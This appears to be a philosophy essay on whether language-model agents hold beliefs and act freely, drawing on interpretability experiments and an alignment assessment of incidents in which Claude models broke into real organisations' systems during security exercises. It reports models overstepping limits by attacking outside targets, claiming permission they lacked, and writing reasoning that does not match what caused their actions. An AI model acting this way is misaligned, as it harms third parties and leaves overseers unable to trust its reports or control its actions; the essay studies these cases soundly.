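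Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three models on games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to infer hidden facts such as an opponent's card from the model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions in four of five comparisons. A similar tool given only the raw information in the prompt did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model had apparently worked out something the prompt did not state.

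A model's answers can therefore be less accurate than its internal states. But those states gave too much weight to the first and most recent events, and over long games they drifted away from what probability theory requires. The models also made poor use of them. In about 95% of games, a player who acted optimally on the information in the probe would have earned more than the model did.

Sobotka and colleagues call these states beliefs, but add that they need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense. For Dretske, a state is a belief only if it controls behaviour because of what it indicates, and a probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for that control, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes.

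### Changing a model's internal states

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often after a false statement that it is New York. While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied pieces of its internal activity into a separate run of the same model, which they used to turn those pieces into text. They then compared how often "Paris" and "New York" appeared in that text, using a score that was positive when the true answer was stronger and negative when the false one was.

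For Google's Gemma model, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false statement and −0.35 when it contained one. Mentioning the wrong city without saying anything false, as in "New York is a city", lowered the score only to 0.34. The score was −0.40 if the prompt attributed the false statement to an encyclopaedia, and −0.22 if it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post. These states therefore responded fairly reasonably to changes in the evidence, which is one of McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs.

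The researchers then did something close to List's difference-making test. They took an internal state that represented the answer the model had not chosen, and added it to the model's activity at intervals while it reasoned. They stopped just before the final answer, and counted a trial as a success if the relative scores of the two possible answers moved in the intended direction. By chance, this would happen about half the time. They also used a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen." They tried 100 examples of each task, with these success rates:

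| Answer that the researchers strengthened | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| True fact | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Implausible meaning of the pronoun | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Plausible meaning of the pronoun | 73.5% | 71.4% |

Adding random noise or an unrelated state had no similar effect. The change could also reverse the final answer when the researchers kept the written reasoning the same, so the internal state could affect the answer without altering the text.

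This is good evidence that these states influence the models' answers, but it doesn't meet the full test. The researchers counted a shift in the scores as a success, so the model might still have given its original answer. List's first counterfactual also requires removing the original state, but the researchers added a competing state alongside it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, got a different result with a model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. A probe applied to the model's internal activity before it began to reason detected with 100% accuracy whether the model had the key, even in situations absent from the probe's training data. But editing internal states of this kind during the reasoning gave the researchers little control over the model's next move. Replacing the written reasoning with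 reasoning from another decision worked much better, because the model then tended to make the move that fitted the new text. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move in that direction.

In this experiment, the written reasoning passes the difference-making test more clearly than the internal states do. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of editing, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that finding information inside a model is not enough to establish a belief, and that researchers have to test each supposed belief separately.

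### Whether stated reasons match the causes

Written reasoning can influence an action without accurately describing what caused it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points during 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately. On average, the move it chose changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 of these decisions, they could identify where the model committed to a move in writing. Its choice had settled before that point in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

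As in Libet's experiment, the order of events does not rule out an effect of deliberation. The model's earlier reasoning may have helped settle its preference, and the experiment with replaced text shows that reasoning can change the move. But when the model writes "I should go left", it is usually reporting a choice it has already made, and some of what it writes before then may be justification.

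Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report their internal states. They showed each model 30 labelled examples and asked it to rate how strongly it represented an answer, as low, medium or high. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When they artificially strengthened the false answer in Gemma, the share of "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. The reports therefore depend partly on the model's internal state, but they are not reliable enough to use alone.

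### What the Claude models did in the security exercises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first relied on such reports. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

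To test the explanation, the researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the records of the incidents, after editing the evidence in front of them. The results for two of the models were as follows:

| Model | What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that its surroundings were real | About 45% |
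| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was real | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | 0% |

The clearer signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted as often as before. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore fails List's first counterfactual, because the action continued without that belief. Only the plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

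Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour, but evidence about whether the company was real did not. A belief that it had permission is therefore a much better candidate for a difference-making cause than a belief about whether the company was real.

A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, and never when the researchers made the company look fictitious. When they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, the model always stopped if they wrote that its surroundings were real and never stopped if they wrote that its surroundings were simulated. What a model writes about its surroundings can therefore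 control its actions in one case and have little effect in another.

We might explain Mythos 5's behaviour without beliefs or goals by saying that it simply continued whatever it was already doing. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It explains the behaviour better than a belief in the simulation does, but it doesn't explain what the model was continuing. Over almost 1,900 steps the model tried many different things, and what they had in common was that each might help to complete the exercise. Jonathan Bennett thinks an explanation should mention a goal in cases like this. We therefore have good reason to keep the goal in the explanation and to doubt the belief.

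In Opus 4.7, words such as "not permitted" might suppress the attack directly, without a belief about permission. The researchers tried only two warnings about permission, so they can't rule this out. But the two warnings came from different places, and a belief about permission explains the effect of both. The belief explanation would be much stronger if many differently worded warnings had the same effect and irrelevant uses of the same words did not.

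Training offers another kind of explanation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias its models towards thinking they are in a simulation. It also thinks Mythos 5 probably behaved worse because some training on respecting limits was left out. Training may explain how the model acquired its tendencies, as an upbringing may explain a person's, but it does not replace an explanation of what the model was trying to do during the exercise.

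Mythos 5 could recognise the relevant evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece on its own, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the model resembles the compulsive hand-washer, who can see good reasons to stop but acts only on extreme ones.

There is also weak evidence that the model's internal states did not match what it wrote. Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. But these descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

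### Acting only when prompted

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that machines do not act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He thinks we should describe the result as a collaboration between people and machines. In reply, List argues that a system can have free will while it is making choices and be on standby the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

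Maud van Lier developed Nyholm's idea in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023). Someone who uses a chatbot to write a text has to choose a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. Van Lier concludes that the agent is the person and the model together.

This describes a chatbot better than it describes recent agents. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the records it analysed no person intervened between the model's steps. People had still set the task, but starting a task is different from controlling its details. An employee whose manager asks for a train booking still chooses how to make it.

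Van Lier's second objection does not depend on prompting. Luciano Floridi defines an agent so broadly that a person and an earthquake both qualify, since each affects its surroundings. Van Lier wants to keep the word for things that have something "up to" them. One of her test cases is a laboratory in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. The laboratory works independently, but only within the limits of its equipment and often by a method that people fixed in advance, so it may be just more advanced automation.

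A language-model agent has a much wider range of actions than such a laboratory, and it can try methods that nobody planned. That makes it harder to dismiss as automation, but it does not show that any of the actions are up to the agent. An incompatibilist would say that if the program is deterministic, none of them are. Language models often generate words partly at random, but randomness would not give them control, just as it would not give the thermostat control.

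### No self to maintain

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the criterion of self-maintenance and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. Unlike a bacterium, a model does not produce or repair itself. It also has no standards of its own, because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and nothing bad happens to the model if it fails. It partly meets the condition of being the source of its own behaviour. A chatbot mostly reacts to prompts, but an agent's output becomes part of its next input, so the agent can influence what it does later.

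They also ask whether the agent is the text, the network that processes it or the computer that runs the network. List answers that free will would belong to the whole AI system, just as it belongs to a person and not to the person's brain. This identifies the agent but doesn't show that the agent has anything to lose.

Barandiaran and Almendros think a person also has a self made up of habits that support one another, and that a philosopher who struggles to write a good article is partly acting to preserve an identity as a philosopher. Voyager's saved programs faintly resembled such habits, since they helped it do things that led to more saved programs, but Voyager had no reason to care if someone deleted them.

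They acknowledge that it is hard to deny these systems agency on theories that define the mind by how it processes representations. List's account is close to such theories, so the disagreement is mainly about what agency is. If an agent must have a standard that comes from its own survival or identity, current language-model agents do not qualify, even if they plan well.

### Ultimate goals and responsibility

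*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, places all current language models at the level of functional autonomy. They fall short of strong free will because they can neither revise their ultimate goals in light of values nor feel anything. The critique's third level, moral responsibility, also requires a system to respond to moral norms and be able to answer for what it does.

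Claude models can at least give up a task. In one of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could no longer complete the exercise and tried eight times to end it. In a rerun of another incident, the researchers told the model that it could stop without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. When they restarted it from the point where its target had disappeared, it stopped within four steps every time. But a task is not an ultimate goal, and training presumably made these models willing to stop. Nobody has shown that a model can reconsider its most basic standards, though people rarely do this either.

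The critique also warns that developers could use List's account to avoid blame by saying the system made the decision. Martela thinks moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, but, like List, he says free will alone is not enough for it.

On Frankfurt's view, an agent and its maker could both be fully responsible, so the agent's free will would not excuse its maker. Even if Mythos 5 freely chose what to do, people left the internet connection open, and Anthropic decided how to train the model.
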